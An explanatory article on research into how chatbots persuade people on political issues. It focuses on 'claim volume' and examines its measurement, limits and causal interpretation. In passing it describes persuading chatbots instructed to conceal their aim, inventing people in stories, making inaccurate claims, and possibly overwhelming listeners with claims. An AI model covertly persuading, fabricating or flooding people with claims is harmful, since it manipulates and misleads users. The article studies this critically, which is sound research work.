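# Information density and claim volume in AI persuasion

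## What is claim volume, and why do researchers think it makes AI persuasive?

Claim volume is the number of fact-checkable claims that a persuader makes in one conversation. "The town had 41 road collisions last year" is fact-checkable because it is specific enough for someone to look up whether it is true, while "our roads are dangerous" is too vague to check. Researchers think claim volume makes AI persuasive because they found that chatbots change people's stated opinions most when they make many fact-checkable claims, and that the number of those claims predicts how far opinions move.

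The main evidence comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), which tested 19 AI models on about 42,000 people in the United Kingdom. Of eight sets of instructions for the AI, the one that asked for facts and evidence changed opinions most, ahead of storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values, and it also produced the most claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which compared AI with lay people, champion debaters and professional canvassers, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that the number of claims also predicts how persuasive people are. In a companion study of election campaigns, chatbots lost more than half of their persuasive power when Hause Lin's team stopped them from using facts and evidence, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political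 opinions by flooding voters*.

An invented case shows what the count picks up. A resident of Dunmarsh, a fictional town, tells a chatbot that she opposes a 20 mph limit on residential streets because it would slow everyone down. The chatbot might reply like this:

> Nobody likes a slower drive home, and it is fair to ask what the town would get for it. The streets would be calmer, for a start. There were 41 collisions on Dunmarsh's residential roads last year, and 9 of them injured a pedestrian. Surely calmer streets are worth a little time, especially near a school.

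Or it might argue for the same policy like this:

> There were 41 collisions on Dunmarsh's residential roads last year, and 9 of them injured a pedestrian. Six of the nine pedestrians were under 16. Eastlow, the next town, brought in a 20 mph limit in 2019, and its yearly collisions fell from 38 to 27. The average car journey there grew by 40 seconds. The new signs cost £62,000, and the county paid for them. Eastlow's bus company dropped its objection after a six-month trial. In a 2022 council survey, 61% of residents wanted to keep the limit.

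The short reply has two fact-checkable claims and the long one has ten. If the long reply persuades the resident more, the result will match the prediction based on claim count. But the long reply also has more words, lacks the sympathetic opening, gives a figure for the delay she was worried about, and addresses cost, which she had not raised. Any of these differences might explain the result.

The *Science* paper calls the count "information density", and the 2026 paper calls it "claim density". Both names are slightly misleading, because density usually means an amount per unit of something, and this count is a total for the whole conversation. The claim rate, the number of claims per 100 words, is a density in the usual sense. It is about 4 for the short reply and 11 for the long one. A conversation can contain more claims than another but have a lower claim rate. For example, six replies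 like the short one would contain 12 claims, more than the long reply has, at about a third of its claim rate.

### How a persuasion experiment works

The *Science* experiments used the same design as most of this research. Each participant, a paid volunteer from the survey website Prolific, received one randomly chosen political statement, such as that the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing then cost more. The participant answered three questions on a scale from 0 to 100: how strongly they supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea (scored in reverse), and whether it would have good consequences. The average of the three answers was the participant's opinion score.

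A computer then randomly assigned most people to a chatbot instructed to persuade them and the rest to a control group. The chatbot was also told not to reveal this aim. Most people in the control group also talked to a chatbot, but about pets, phones, books or working from home. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, including in traits that nobody measured. Conversations lasted two to ten turns, and those with the persuading chatbot averaged about nine minutes. Afterwards, everyone answered the same three questions again.

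The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average opinion after the conversation. Researchers compare the groups, rather than each person's first and second scores, because people who rate the same statement twice often give different numbers even when nothing has happened in between. If the average goes from 48 to 60 among people who heard the arguments and from 48 to 50 in the control group, the effect is 10 points, because the other 2 would have occurred without the arguments. Analysts also adjust for the first rating so that chance differences in where people started add less noise to the result.

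A control group of this kind does not rule out politeness. Unlike people who chatted about cats, people who have just heard a chatbot argue for net zero can guess which answer the researchers might be hoping for, and some of the measured effect could come from giving that answer to be polite. The best way to check is to ask them again later. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained after a month, and in the 2026 contest a small part of AI's effect lasted for five to ten months. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that mere compliance would be unlikely to produce such a lasting effect. That seems right about the part that lasted, but the part that faded could have been either forgotten persuasion or politeness.

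### What an effect of 10 percentage points means

An effect of 10 percentage points means that average opinion among the people who heard the arguments ended up 10 points higher, on the 0–100 scale, than in the control group. It does not mean that the chatbot converted 10% of them. In a group of 100 people, the average rises by 10 points if everyone moves up 10 points, or if 20 people move up 50 points and the other 80 don't move.

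How many people switch from opposing a policy to supporting it depends on where they started. A 10-point shift takes someone from 45 to 55, past the midpoint of the scale, but someone who moves from 15 to 25 is still firmly opposed, and someone who moves from 70 to 80 already supported the policy. In the 2026 contest, the AI's average effect was about 14 points, yet 48% of initial opponents supported the policy after talking to the AI. These figures are compatible because the 48% counts everyone who switched sides, however far they moved. It is also a raw share, which doesn't subtract the opponents who would have switched after a conversation about phones.

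Press summaries can also mislead by giving relative gains. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025), a summary from the London School of Economics, where some of the researchers work, reports that certain prompts made chatbots 27 per cent more persuasive. On the 100-point opinion scale, the effect rose from 8.3 to 10.6 points. The gain is real and the experiment was large enough to measure it well, but it is a little over 2 points.

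### Models, prompts, post-training and scale

A language model is a computer program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. It writes by making that prediction repeatedly, a fragment of a word at a time. A chatbot is a language model that its developer has set up for conversation. Both developers and users can change how a chatbot argues. The *Science* study varied the model and its scale, the post-training, the prompt, and personalization, which means giving the AI information about the person it is talking to.

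Scale is the size of the model. The researchers measured it by the amount of computation used in pre-training, the first and longest phase of training. By outside estimates, their largest models used more than 10,000 times as much computation as their smallest. Many people had expected scale to be the worrying factor, because the most persuasive systems would then belong to whoever could afford the biggest computers.

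Post-training is any further training after that first phase, and it shapes how the model behaves. It turns a text predictor into something that can answer questions and hold a conversation. Persuasion post-training aims specifically to make the model's replies more persuasive. One version continues training the model on conversations that had changed people's views unusually much. In another, reward-model selection, the unchanged model generates a dozen or more candidate replies at each turn, and a second model picks the one it predicts will persuade most.

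A prompt is a written instruction that the model receives before or during a conversation, often without the person chatting seeing it. Prompts don't change the model itself, so people can use them without technical skills. The simplest prompt in the *Science* study told the model to be as persuasive as it could. The information prompt told it to act as a canvasser who persuades people with evidence. It also told the model to lead with data and research findings, cite specific studies, correct common misconceptions and "focus on NEW information that they are unlikely to be aware of".

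Prompts and post-training increased persuasion more than scale or personalization did. Researchers became interested in claim volume because, across all these changes, the ones that made a chatbot more persuasive also tended to make it produce more claims. University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* reports that claim volume accounts for roughly half of the explainable variation in persuasion. Since so many different changes raise both together, they may all work through the same mechanism.

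### Correlate, cause and mediator

That suspicion is a claim about causes, but a count can predict persuasion without causing it. Suppose a runner hires a coach, who has her run more kilometres each week. Her race times improve, and she wears out more shoes. Worn-out shoes predict faster races, but they are only a correlate, since sanding the soles would not make anyone quicker. The coach is a cause, because hiring one changes the result. The weekly distance is a mediator, a variable through which a cause produces its effect. One way to test that is to keep the coach but hold the distance at its old level. If the improvement disappears, it came from the extra distance. If some of it remains, the coach must also be helping in another way, perhaps by correcting her stride.

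The researchers assigned prompts at random, so they can say with some confidence that the information prompt changed opinions more than the plain one did. They did not assign the number of claims. The information prompt raised that number, but it also led the model to offer more novel material, cite more studies and pay more attention to misconceptions. Claim volume could be how the prompt or post-training persuades people, or it could be closer to a by-product of a fuller and better argument.

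Published summaries often skip the step between association and causation. Oxford's has the causal heading "Information density drives persuasiveness", and Hackenburg and colleagues call information density a key mechanism in the *Science* paper. Much of their support for this is a strong association between average claim counts and average opinions. That association makes mediation plausible, but it does not show what would happen if a chatbot made ten more claims and changed nothing else.

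### Informed or overwhelmed

Even if the number of claims is a cause, it could work in two different ways. First, listeners may learn relevant facts and change their opinions in response. The Dunmarsh resident thought a lower limit would slow her down a lot, learns that it slowed drivers in Eastlow by 40 seconds, and objects less. A longer list of claims would persuade her more because it contains more facts she didn't know, or because it is more likely to include the one that matters to her. The *Science* paper links its results to this explanation. It draws on earlier experiments in which new information moved people's political attitudes in the direction of the information, largely regardless of their starting beliefs. It contrasts this work with theories of politically motivated reasoning, which hold that people judge facts by their group loyalties, so evidence is unlikely to persuade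 them much.

On the other reading, listeners face more claims than they can answer. The resident might have a good objection to the Eastlow comparison (perhaps a bypass opened there in the same year), but by the time she thinks of it the conversation has moved on to signs, buses and a survey. She gives way because she has run out of replies, and ten weak claims might have persuaded her as well as ten strong ones. She might also not weigh the claims at all and take their number as a sign that the case must be strong, which would leave her no better informed, though not exactly overwhelmed.

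Hackenburg and colleagues write in the 2026 paper that citizens could end up better informed or overwhelmed by information, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data why the number of claims matters. If claims persuade people by informing them, false or irrelevant claims should persuade less than true and relevant ones, at least when listeners can tell them apart. But if claims persuade by overwhelming people, their quality should matter little, and extra time to think and reply should weaken the effect.

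Commentators call the second reading a Gish gallop, the debating tactic of making so many arguments, whatever their quality, that an opponent cannot answer them all in the time available. *AI is getting dangerously good at political persuasion* (2025), an opinion column in The Star, applies the term to chatbots that produce around 25 claims in a ten-minute conversation. That figure describes one of the most persuasive models under the information prompt; the average across all conversations in the *Science* study was 5.6. Text also differs from a live debate because a reader can scroll back and ask about a single point. Still, at 25 claims in ten minutes, a reader has an average of 24 seconds per claim, which is seldom enough time to check it.

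## How are the claims in a conversation counted?

Language models count the claims. The *Science* study produced more than 91,000 persuasive conversations, too many for people to read closely, so Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o, which was also one of the chatbots they were testing. The count depends on the instructions they gave it and on how it separated one claim from the next.

### From messages to a total

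GPT-4o processed the persuading chatbots' messages one at a time and returned a numbered list of the fact-checkable claims it found in each, or an empty list if it found none. The claim volume of a conversation is the combined length of those lists. GPT-4o found 466,769 claims in 668,823 messages, about 0.70 per message. The overall average was 5.6 claims per conversation, which matches 0.70 per message over about eight chatbot messages, the approximate number per conversation in the first of the three experiments. At least 30% of the messages must have contained no claims. This is plausible because some of the eight prompts instructed the chatbot to tell stories or ask questions before offering any facts.

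Hackenburg and colleagues told GPT-4o to extract all claims "in their most complete form", including any place, date, source or qualification that affects the meaning. Each claim had to make sense to someone who had not seen the conversation, so GPT-4o had to replace phrases like "your area" with the area's name. It also had to leave out anything "very obvious or extremely common knowledge", so the count depends partly on what GPT-4o classifies as common knowledge.

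Each claim had to stand alone because a version of GPT-4o with web search then rated it separately, from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), and gave a short explanation and its sources. The researchers treated claims rated above 50 as accurate, and 81% met that threshold. The rating doesn't affect the count, so an invented statistic adds as much to claim volume as a real one.

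### Checking the count against people

To check whether GPT-4o counts claims the way a person would, Hackenburg and colleagues hired two professional fact-checkers to count the claims in 198 of the messages and score their accuracy. The researchers then compared the average of the two fact-checkers' answers with the models' answers. The correlation was 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy, where 1 means the two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

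A correlation of 0.87 is good evidence that GPT-4o ranks messages by number of claims in roughly the order people would, but not that its totals match theirs. If GPT-4o had found exactly two claims for every one the fact-checkers found, the correlation would still have been 1. The check therefore supports comparisons, such as "this prompt produced more claims than that one", better than exact counts, such as "this conversation contained 25 claims".

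The choice of messages probably also raised the correlation, because the researchers picked them so that the counts were spread evenly from 0 to 10. The full set averages 0.70 claims per message, so at least about two-thirds of its messages must contain one claim or none, and a high correlation is harder to reach when most values are nearly the same. However, the study's main comparisons use averages over thousands of conversations, in which random miscounts largely cancel out.

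The validation provides little evidence about miscounts that always favour one kind of message, and these do not cancel out. All 198 messages came from a single chatbot, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and none was chosen to represent more than ten claims. Later models make many more claims. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o averaged over 25 per conversation under the information prompt. If those conversations also had about eight messages each, that is about three claims per message, well within the tested range, so the reliance on one model looks like the more serious limit. Suppose that one model presents three figures in a bulleted list and another puts the same three in one long sentence. GPT-4o might count three claims in the list and one in the sentence, which would make the first model appear better informed.

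Also, none of the 198 messages were written by people. That matters for the 2026 contest between AI and human persuaders, in which Hackenburg and colleagues ran a similar two-step pipeline on both sides' messages and compared the counts.

### Where one claim ends and the next begins

Suppose that the Dunmarsh resident, still doubtful about the 20 mph limit, asks the chatbot whether drivers would obey it. It replies:

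> I understand the worry about enforcement, and it deserves an answer. Police in Eastlow issued 212 speeding fines in 2021. The council then put up four speed displays, which cost £3,100 each, and fines fell to 96 in 2023. Surely a driver who sees their speed flash up will slow down.

A coarse rule might count each sentence that contains something checkable. The reply then has two claims, in its second and third sentences. A finer rule might count each detail that someone could look up separately, which gives four: the 212 fines, the four displays, their price, and the 96 fines. An even finer rule could also count the order of events, since the argument works only if the displays went up before the fines fell.

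Now suppose the chatbot has to be brief. It drops the sympathetic opening, the closing appeal and the price of the displays, and keeps the rest.

| Version of the reply | Words | Claims, coarse rule | Per 100 words | Claims, fine rule | Per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 50 | 2 | 4.0 | 4 | 8.0 |
| Brief | 24 | 2 | 8.3 | 3 | 12.5 |

Under the fine rule, the brief reply has a lower claim volume and a higher claim rate than the full one. Under the coarse rule, both replies have the same volume, although the brief one gives the resident one fact fewer. The instruction to extract claims in their most complete form probably makes GPT-4o count more coarsely, because the date and context must stay attached to the claim. But the instruction doesn't specify how to divide a sentence that contains several facts.

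The number of claims and the claim rate can also move in opposite directions in real conversations. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) studied chatbots that argued against conspiracy theories their participants believed. In one condition, they told the AI to keep its replies as short as it could while still being persuasive. The AI's text fell from an average of 1,226 words per conversation to 588, but the number of claims fell only from 26.2 to 17.7, so the claim rate rose from about 2.1 to 3.0 per 100 words. The model had mostly cut its attempts to build rapport and kept its evidence, and the shorter replies did not detectably weaken the effect on belief.

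In the 2026 contest, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI persuaders write at human length and speed. The unconstrained AI made about 37 claims per conversation in messages that averaged 294 words, while the constrained AI made about 12 in messages that averaged 55 words. The two kinds of conversation had almost the same number of turns, so the rate rose from roughly 1.9 to 3.4 claims per 100 words even though the number of claims fell by two-thirds. The constrained AI was less persuasive, which is the opposite of what a reader would expect from taking the paper's term "claim density" literally.

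A persuader can also raise both at once. After coaching, the elite debaters in that contest wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more claims per conversation. Unless they sent many more messages per conversation, most of the increase in claims came from making more claims per word.

### Six kinds of claim

Costello and colleagues classified the chatbots' claims as well as counting them. They had GPT-4.1 extract "only specific factual claims", whether true or false, and leave out opinions, advice and general rhetoric. Gemini 3 Flash then assigned each claim to one of 30 subtypes, which the researchers grouped into six types. The shares below come from their two experiments, the first with GPT-4 as the persuader and the second with GPT-5.2.

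| Type of claim | What it covers | Example | GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific empirical | Checkable statements about events, records, findings or physical evidence | The Apollo flag had a rod along its top edge | 47.4% | 37.2% |
| Inferential-logical | Reasoning about what would follow if the theory were true | A faked moon landing would have needed thousands of people to keep a secret | 4.1% | 16.4% |
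| Meta-epistemic | How to judge evidence and sources | Mistrust of billionaires is not evidence | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| Moral or political | Judgements about rights, power, justice or harm | Letting such an attack happen would be a terrible crime | 6.2% | 1.7% |
| Minimal | Definitions and background that settle very little | Federalism divides power between national and state governments | 24.1% | 22.5% |
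| General or underspecified | Statements too broad or hedged to verify as written | Governments do hide things, mostly for military reasons | 15.2% | 18.9% |

Although the researchers asked only for specific factual claims, fewer than half of the extracted claims are what most people would mean by "fact-checkable claim". Nearly a quarter are true but contain almost no information, and about a sixth are too vague to check.

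The difference between total claims and specific empirical claims is clearest in a condition where the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. GPT-4.1, which counted the claims, still found 7.1 per conversation. Only 0.7 of these were specific empirical claims, compared with about 13 in the other conditions of that experiment. Someone who saw only the total would think the chatbot had used seven facts per conversation, when it had largely followed the instruction to avoid them.

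The sorting also has weaknesses. The researchers devised the six types after extracting the claims and finding that an earlier set of five grouped different kinds of claims together. Gemini also classified each claim without the surrounding conversation, so it could not identify when a background fact was exactly what a particular believer had got wrong.

### Why counts from different studies do not share a scale

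*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, August 2026) comes closest to repeating the original count. Its experiment tested whether people resist a chatbot more when they know its aim. It reused the *Science* study's information prompt, 60 of its policy issues and its extraction instruction, with a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, as the persuader. The pipeline found 12,681 claims in 6,324 messages, or 2.01 per message, nearly three times the earlier figure of 0.70.

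Rauchfleisch and Jungherr call the newer model the most obvious explanation for the difference between 0.70 and 2.01 claims per message, but warn that they did not run a controlled comparison. The warning deserves more weight than the explanation, because 0.70 is an average over all eight prompts and every model in the *Science* study, including some very small ones, while 2.01 comes from the information prompt alone. The fairest comparison is with the March 2025 version of GPT-4o under that same prompt, which probably made at least three claims per message, more than the newer model did.

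Comparing the other studies with these two shows the difficulty. Some per-message figures are rough because they come from dividing one average by another.

| Study and condition | AI messages per conversation | Claims per message | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, *Science* study, all prompts and models | about 8 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, information prompt | 4.2 | 2.0 | 8.5 |
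| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 contest, unconstrained AI | 6.5 | 5.7 | 37 |
| Costello and colleagues, AI told to avoid facts | 3 | 2.4 | 7.1 |
| Costello and colleagues, standard condition, GPT-4 | 3 | 8.7 | 26.2 |
| Costello and colleagues, standard condition, GPT-5.2 | 3 | 14.2 | 42.6 |

These numbers are probably not comparable, because the studies counted claims differently and in different kinds of conversation. On a single scale, they would mean that a chatbot told to avoid facts was more informative than the average persuader in the *Science* study. Costello and colleagues did not tell GPT-4.1 to exclude common knowledge, so their counts can include background statements that GPT-4o was told to skip in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues. The AI messages in their standard GPT-4 condition ran to about 400 words each. There may also be more names, dates and documents to cite about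 the Kennedy assassination than about council tax. A study that allows ten turns also gives a chatbot more chances to make claims than one that allows six.

Running a single pipeline over every study's transcripts would solve this problem. The counts for the 2026 contest are public, but outsiders cannot recount the full set of conversations under a different rule, because a policy of the UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, prevents them from sharing more than 24 examples.

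Comparisons within one study are more reliable because the same pipeline counted the claims in every group. If a finer splitting rule doubled every count, the correlation between claims and persuasion would stay the same, but the persuasion attributed to each claim would halve. An estimate of how far one more claim moves opinion therefore holds only for the pipeline that produced it, and multiplying it by a count from another study could give a misleading result.

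### What the count leaves out

Hackenburg and colleagues describe the information in their conversations as claims "potentially relevant" to the argument, but the extraction instruction omits, among other things, any test of relevance. If the chatbot told the Dunmarsh resident when Eastlow built its town hall, the total would go up by one.

The count also ignores whether a claim is new to the listener. The common-knowledge rule removes only what nearly everyone knows. If the resident sat on Dunmarsh's road safety committee, she might have heard all ten claims in the chatbot's longer pitch before, and her conversation would still score ten. This is a problem for the idea that claims persuade by informing people, because that idea depends on how many facts are new to the listener, which none of these pipelines measures.

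The number of claims is also a poor measure of how strong an argument is. Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the AI's first message in each conversation on 16 persuasion strategies. They used the ratings to score how heavily the message rebutted the believer's own points with contrary evidence, alternative explanations and flaws in logic. Across all eight conditions, messages with more claims scored higher on rebuttal, with a correlation of 0.28, but this came mainly from the chatbot that avoided facts, which was low on both measures. Without that condition the correlation was −0.13, and within the standard condition it was −0.30, so messages with more claims tended to contain less rebuttal. Perhaps a message that carefully takes one argument apart has less room for separate facts.

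Repetition can inflate the total because GPT-4o reads each message separately and can't check whether the chatbot made the same point in an earlier one. In the conspiracy experiments, only about 1% of extracted claims had the same wording as another, which suggests that verbatim repetition is rare, but a paraphrase of an earlier claim would still count as new.

Finally, an argument can persuade through reasoning that contains no fact-checkable claims. "Forty seconds is a small price for a child's safety" adds nothing to a count of such claims, though it turns the Eastlow figures into a case for the speed limit. Sorting claims by type captures some of this reasoning. Inferential claims made up 4% of the total when GPT-4 argued against conspiracy theories and 16% when GPT-5.2 did, a shift towards reasoning that the raw counts don't show.

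## What did the largest experiment find about facts and persuasion?

In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that instructing the AI to argue with facts and evidence changed opinions most, and that instructions that led to more claims tended to persuade more. The first result is solid because the researchers randomly assigned each instruction to about 10,000 conversations. The second result compares only eight instructions, so the strength of the link is much less certain than readers might expect from such a large study.

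### Three experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments on adults in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025. They preregistered each one, publishing their main planned analyses in advance so readers can distinguish those from analyses added later.

In the first experiment, 13 models, from very small open ones to GPT-4o, argued about ten policies. Most participants then had a second conversation, always with GPT-4o, about a policy from a much longer list. The second experiment tested persuasion post-training, and the third compared four commercial chatbots: two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3. Altogether, the study covered 19 models and 707 policies.

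The first ten policies came from YouGov polls. The researchers chose ones with moderate public support, so that opinions had room to change. They built the other 697 from YouGov's list of topics and from positions that GPT-4o wrote on 15 areas of British politics, such as housing, immigration and defence. They describe the set as politically balanced, although by their own classification 49% of the positions lean towards Labour and 31% towards the Conservatives. The lean towards Labour matters little for comparing instructions, because each was tested on roughly the same mix of policies.

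The study produced 76,977 sets of answers from 42,357 people, because many people took part in more than one experiment. In their July 2025 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues gave only the larger number and described it as the number of participants. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* also reported almost 77,000 participants, though the study had only a little over half that many separate people. The overlap doesn't bias the comparisons, because the computer assigned people afresh each time.

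Participants could leave after two turns and still receive their fee, but they stayed for seven on average. Between 1.7% and 3.5% dropped out before giving their final opinion. Dropout can bias a randomized comparison if more people leave under one instruction than another, but Hackenburg and colleagues found no detectable difference in dropout between the eight instructions.

Some participants read a single 200-word message from the AI instead of talking to it. The message moved opinions by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and by 6.9 when GPT-4.5 did. Conversations moved opinions by 2.9 points more than the message with GPT-4o and 3.6 points more with GPT-4.5. A chatbot can make more claims in a conversation, but it can also answer objections, and this comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

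### Eight ways to argue

Every persuading chatbot's core task was to win support for the policy, or to strengthen that support if the person already agreed. In most conversations, the chatbot also received one of eight prompts, each based on a different strategy. The table shows how far each prompt moved opinions compared with the basic one, averaged over all three experiments, and how many claims the chatbots made with each prompt in the third.

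| Prompt | What the chatbot had to do | Points compared with the basic prompt | Claims per conversation, third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Argue from data, studies and expert opinion, and lead with the strongest evidence | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Mixed ("mega") | Switch between the other six strategies as seems best | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Combine many kinds of argument and rebut every objection | +1.26 | 12.8 |
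| Norms | Show that similar people and respected figures agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Tell vivid personal stories and ask for the person's own | −0.02 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | Find out the person's values and connect the policy to them | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Ask and listen first, and argue only once the person's view is clear | −1.53 | 2.4 |

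The information prompt was 2.29 points more persuasive than the prompt with no special strategy. The 95% interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data well, runs from 1.84 to 2.75, so the advantage is clearly real. But all eight prompts changed opinions, and the prompt with no special strategy had an effect of 8.34 points, most of the information prompt's 10.60. Those two effects differ by 2.26 points rather than 2.29 because the researchers averaged the direct comparisons between prompts separately from the comparisons with the control group.

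The information prompt produced the largest gain over the basic prompt in three of the four sets of conversations. The exception was the set in which the 13 models argued about the first ten policies. There, the debate prompt gained 1.97 points over the basic prompt and the information prompt gained 1.41, a difference that chance could explain.

Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than giving the chatbot no strategy. Both strategies begin with questions. Under the deep-canvassing prompt, the chatbot would ask the Dunmarsh resident what she thinks of the 20 mph limit, repeat her worries back, and only then bring in evidence. In a conversation of seven turns, that leaves less time for arguments of any kind. This late start could explain both the small number of claims and the smaller effect.

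To check whether the chatbots followed these instructions, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o grade 1,000 of the conversations for how heavily they used each strategy. Under every prompt, the strategy the chatbot was told to use received the highest score. No person checked the grades, and the researchers advise readers to treat them with caution. Still, the grades make it unlikely that deep canvassing did badly because the chatbots ignored the prompt.

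The ranking may also be specific to AI. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that listening and storytelling could persuade less when an AI uses them, for instance because people find AI less empathetic, and that their results do not show these strategies to be weak in general. The storytelling prompt also told the chatbot to describe someone it had recently spoken to online. The chatbot had to make that person up, and anyone who knows they may be talking to an AI has good reason to doubt the story. Facts, in contrast, might carry more weight when they come from a chatbot. Jillian Fisher, a researcher at the University of Washington, told Science News that people may see humans as more fallible than machines.

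### How much personalization added

Before the study, many people worried that AI would persuade by tailoring its arguments to each person. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways to do this. The simplest added the person's first rating and their written reasons for it to the prompt. The second trained models on conversations in which the AI had such information, and the third gave such information to the model that chose among candidate replies. The second and third methods also used details such as age, education, political party and trust in AI.

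On average, personalization added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, and no version of it added more than one point. The information prompt added about five times as much without using any prior data about the listener.

However, the comparison understates how much tailoring took place, because a chatbot without a profile can still respond to whatever the person writes. If the Dunmarsh resident says in her first message that she hates delays, the chatbot can give her the 40-second figure without her profile. The 0.43 points measure what advance knowledge adds to a conversation that is already responsive, so a relevant reply may still be more persuasive than a generic one.

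### Why the researchers compared prompts rather than people

The ranking of prompts shows that asking the chatbot for facts makes it more persuasive. A more general test would check, across all 91,000 conversations, whether people who received more claims changed their opinions more. But such a link could appear even if the claims had no effect, because the number of claims also depends on the listener and the policy being discussed. A curious person asks for evidence, stays longer and receives more claims, and might have been easier to persuade anyway. Some policies also have more published statistics behind them than others.

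Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the averages for each prompt. They had four sets of conversations, two from the first experiment and one from each of the other two. Within each set, they calculated the average number of claims under each prompt and the average opinion afterwards, which gave 32 pairs of numbers. Prompts were assigned at random, so curious people and well-documented policies should be about equally common under each prompt, and can't explain why one prompt produced both more claims and higher support than another.

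But the prompts differed in more than the number of claims. The debate prompt, for example, also told the chatbot to rebut every objection.

### The slope: 0.30 points per claim

Across the 32 pairs, each additional claim was associated with opinions 0.30 points higher (interval 0.23 to 0.38). This slope predicts opinions 3 points higher for a prompt that produces ten more claims per conversation than another.

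The norms prompt fits the slope badly. In the third experiment it produced 12.0 claims per conversation, nearly as many as the debate prompt's 12.8, so the two should have been about equally persuasive. But average opinion afterwards was 72.8 under the debate prompt and 70.8 under the norms prompt. The basic prompt produced about a third as many claims as the norms prompt, yet average opinion was higher, at 71.7. The norms prompt asked for statistics about local support and endorsements from respected figures, which are as checkable as a collision rate. Perhaps learning that 61% of her neighbours support a speed limit gives the Dunmarsh resident less reason to change her mind than learning that collisions fell.

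The slope of 0.30 points per claim is also an average over quite different cases. In the first experiment's GPT-4o conversations, replacing the basic prompt with the information prompt added 6.4 claims and 2.7 points, or about 0.41 points per claim. In the third experiment, the same change added 17.5 claims but only 2.8 points, or about 0.16 per claim. Each additional claim may persuade less when there are already many, or the newer models may have added weaker claims. Either way, multiplying 0.30 by a large number of claims could badly overstate the effect.

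### The correlation, and why its interval is so wide

The slope gives the size of the typical difference, and the correlation measures how closely the prompts follow that pattern. Hackenburg and colleagues put the correlation at 0.77 in the published version (interval 0.09 to 0.99). It was nearly the same in the preprint, at 0.76 (interval 0.05 to 0.99).

The interval is so wide that the data are compatible with the number of claims accounting for about 98% of the differences in persuasion between prompts (a correlation of 0.99) or less than 1% (a correlation of 0.09). Values near the top of the interval fit the data better than values near the bottom, and zero is just outside it.

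A study with tens of thousands of people can still leave a lot of uncertainty if it compares only a few cases. Suppose someone wants to know whether expensive restaurants get better ratings, and surveys 10,000 diners at each of eight restaurants. The survey will measure each restaurant's rating very precisely. But if two or three of the eight happen to be cheap and bad, the link between price and quality will look stronger than it is across the city. The researcher would need to add restaurants to fix this, because surveying more diners would only make the same eight ratings more precise.

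Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the correlation across eight prompts, treating each prompt as one data point. They used the four sets of conversations to measure each prompt more precisely. Their method also corrected for the remaining chance error in the averages, which would otherwise make the correlation look weaker than it is.

The pattern does repeat within those eight prompts. In each of the four sets, the published averages for claims and persuasion have a correlation between 0.83 and 0.95 when calculated directly, without the researchers' statistical model. Leaving out the information prompt, which produced far more claims than the others, still gives correlations between 0.77 and 0.95, so the link does not depend on that prompt alone. These results make it very likely that claims and persuasion go together among these eight prompts. They are much weaker evidence about untested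 prompts, because all four sets measure the same eight.

This also affects how much to trust the slope's much narrower interval. The published output lists terms for the experiment and the number of claims but none for the prompt. If the researchers treated the 32 averages as independent, the interval from 0.23 to 0.38 is probably too narrow, because all 32 come from eight prompts.

Hackenburg and colleagues also repeated the analysis with a measure that doesn't involve counting claims. After the conversation, participants rated their agreement with "I feel like I learned a lot" from 0 to 100. Across prompts, the correlation between this rating and persuasion was 0.90, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.00. This eases the worry that GPT-4o and the human fact-checkers both overcount claims in a certain style of writing. However, participants who had just changed their minds may have concluded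 that they must have learned something, which would produce a high correlation even if the information had played a small part.

### How the researchers arrived at 44%

In a supplementary analysis of everything they had varied, not just the prompts, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that claim volume explains 44% of the variability in persuasive effects between conditions. A condition is one combination of experiment, model, post-training, prompt and personalization. For example, one condition was GPT-4.5 in the third experiment with reward-model selection, the debate prompt and no personal information.

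They calculated the figure in five steps:

1. They trained a random forest to predict the average number of claims in each condition. A random forest is a program that builds many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the data, and averages their answers. It used only the features that define the condition, such as the model and the prompt.
2. They obtained each prediction from a forest trained on other parts of the data, so that it could not simply memorize the conversations it was predicting.
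3. They fitted a regression, a formula that predicts one quantity from others, to participants' final opinions. It used the first opinion, the experiment and the predicted number of claims. They noted its R², the share of the variation in final opinions that the formula accounts for.
4. They fitted the same regression without the predicted number of claims, to see how much the first opinion and the experiment account for on their own. This is the baseline.
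5. They trained another random forest to predict the average change of opinion in each condition directly, without going through claims, and added its predictions to the regression from step 3. This gives the upper bound: roughly the most that anyone could explain by knowing the condition.

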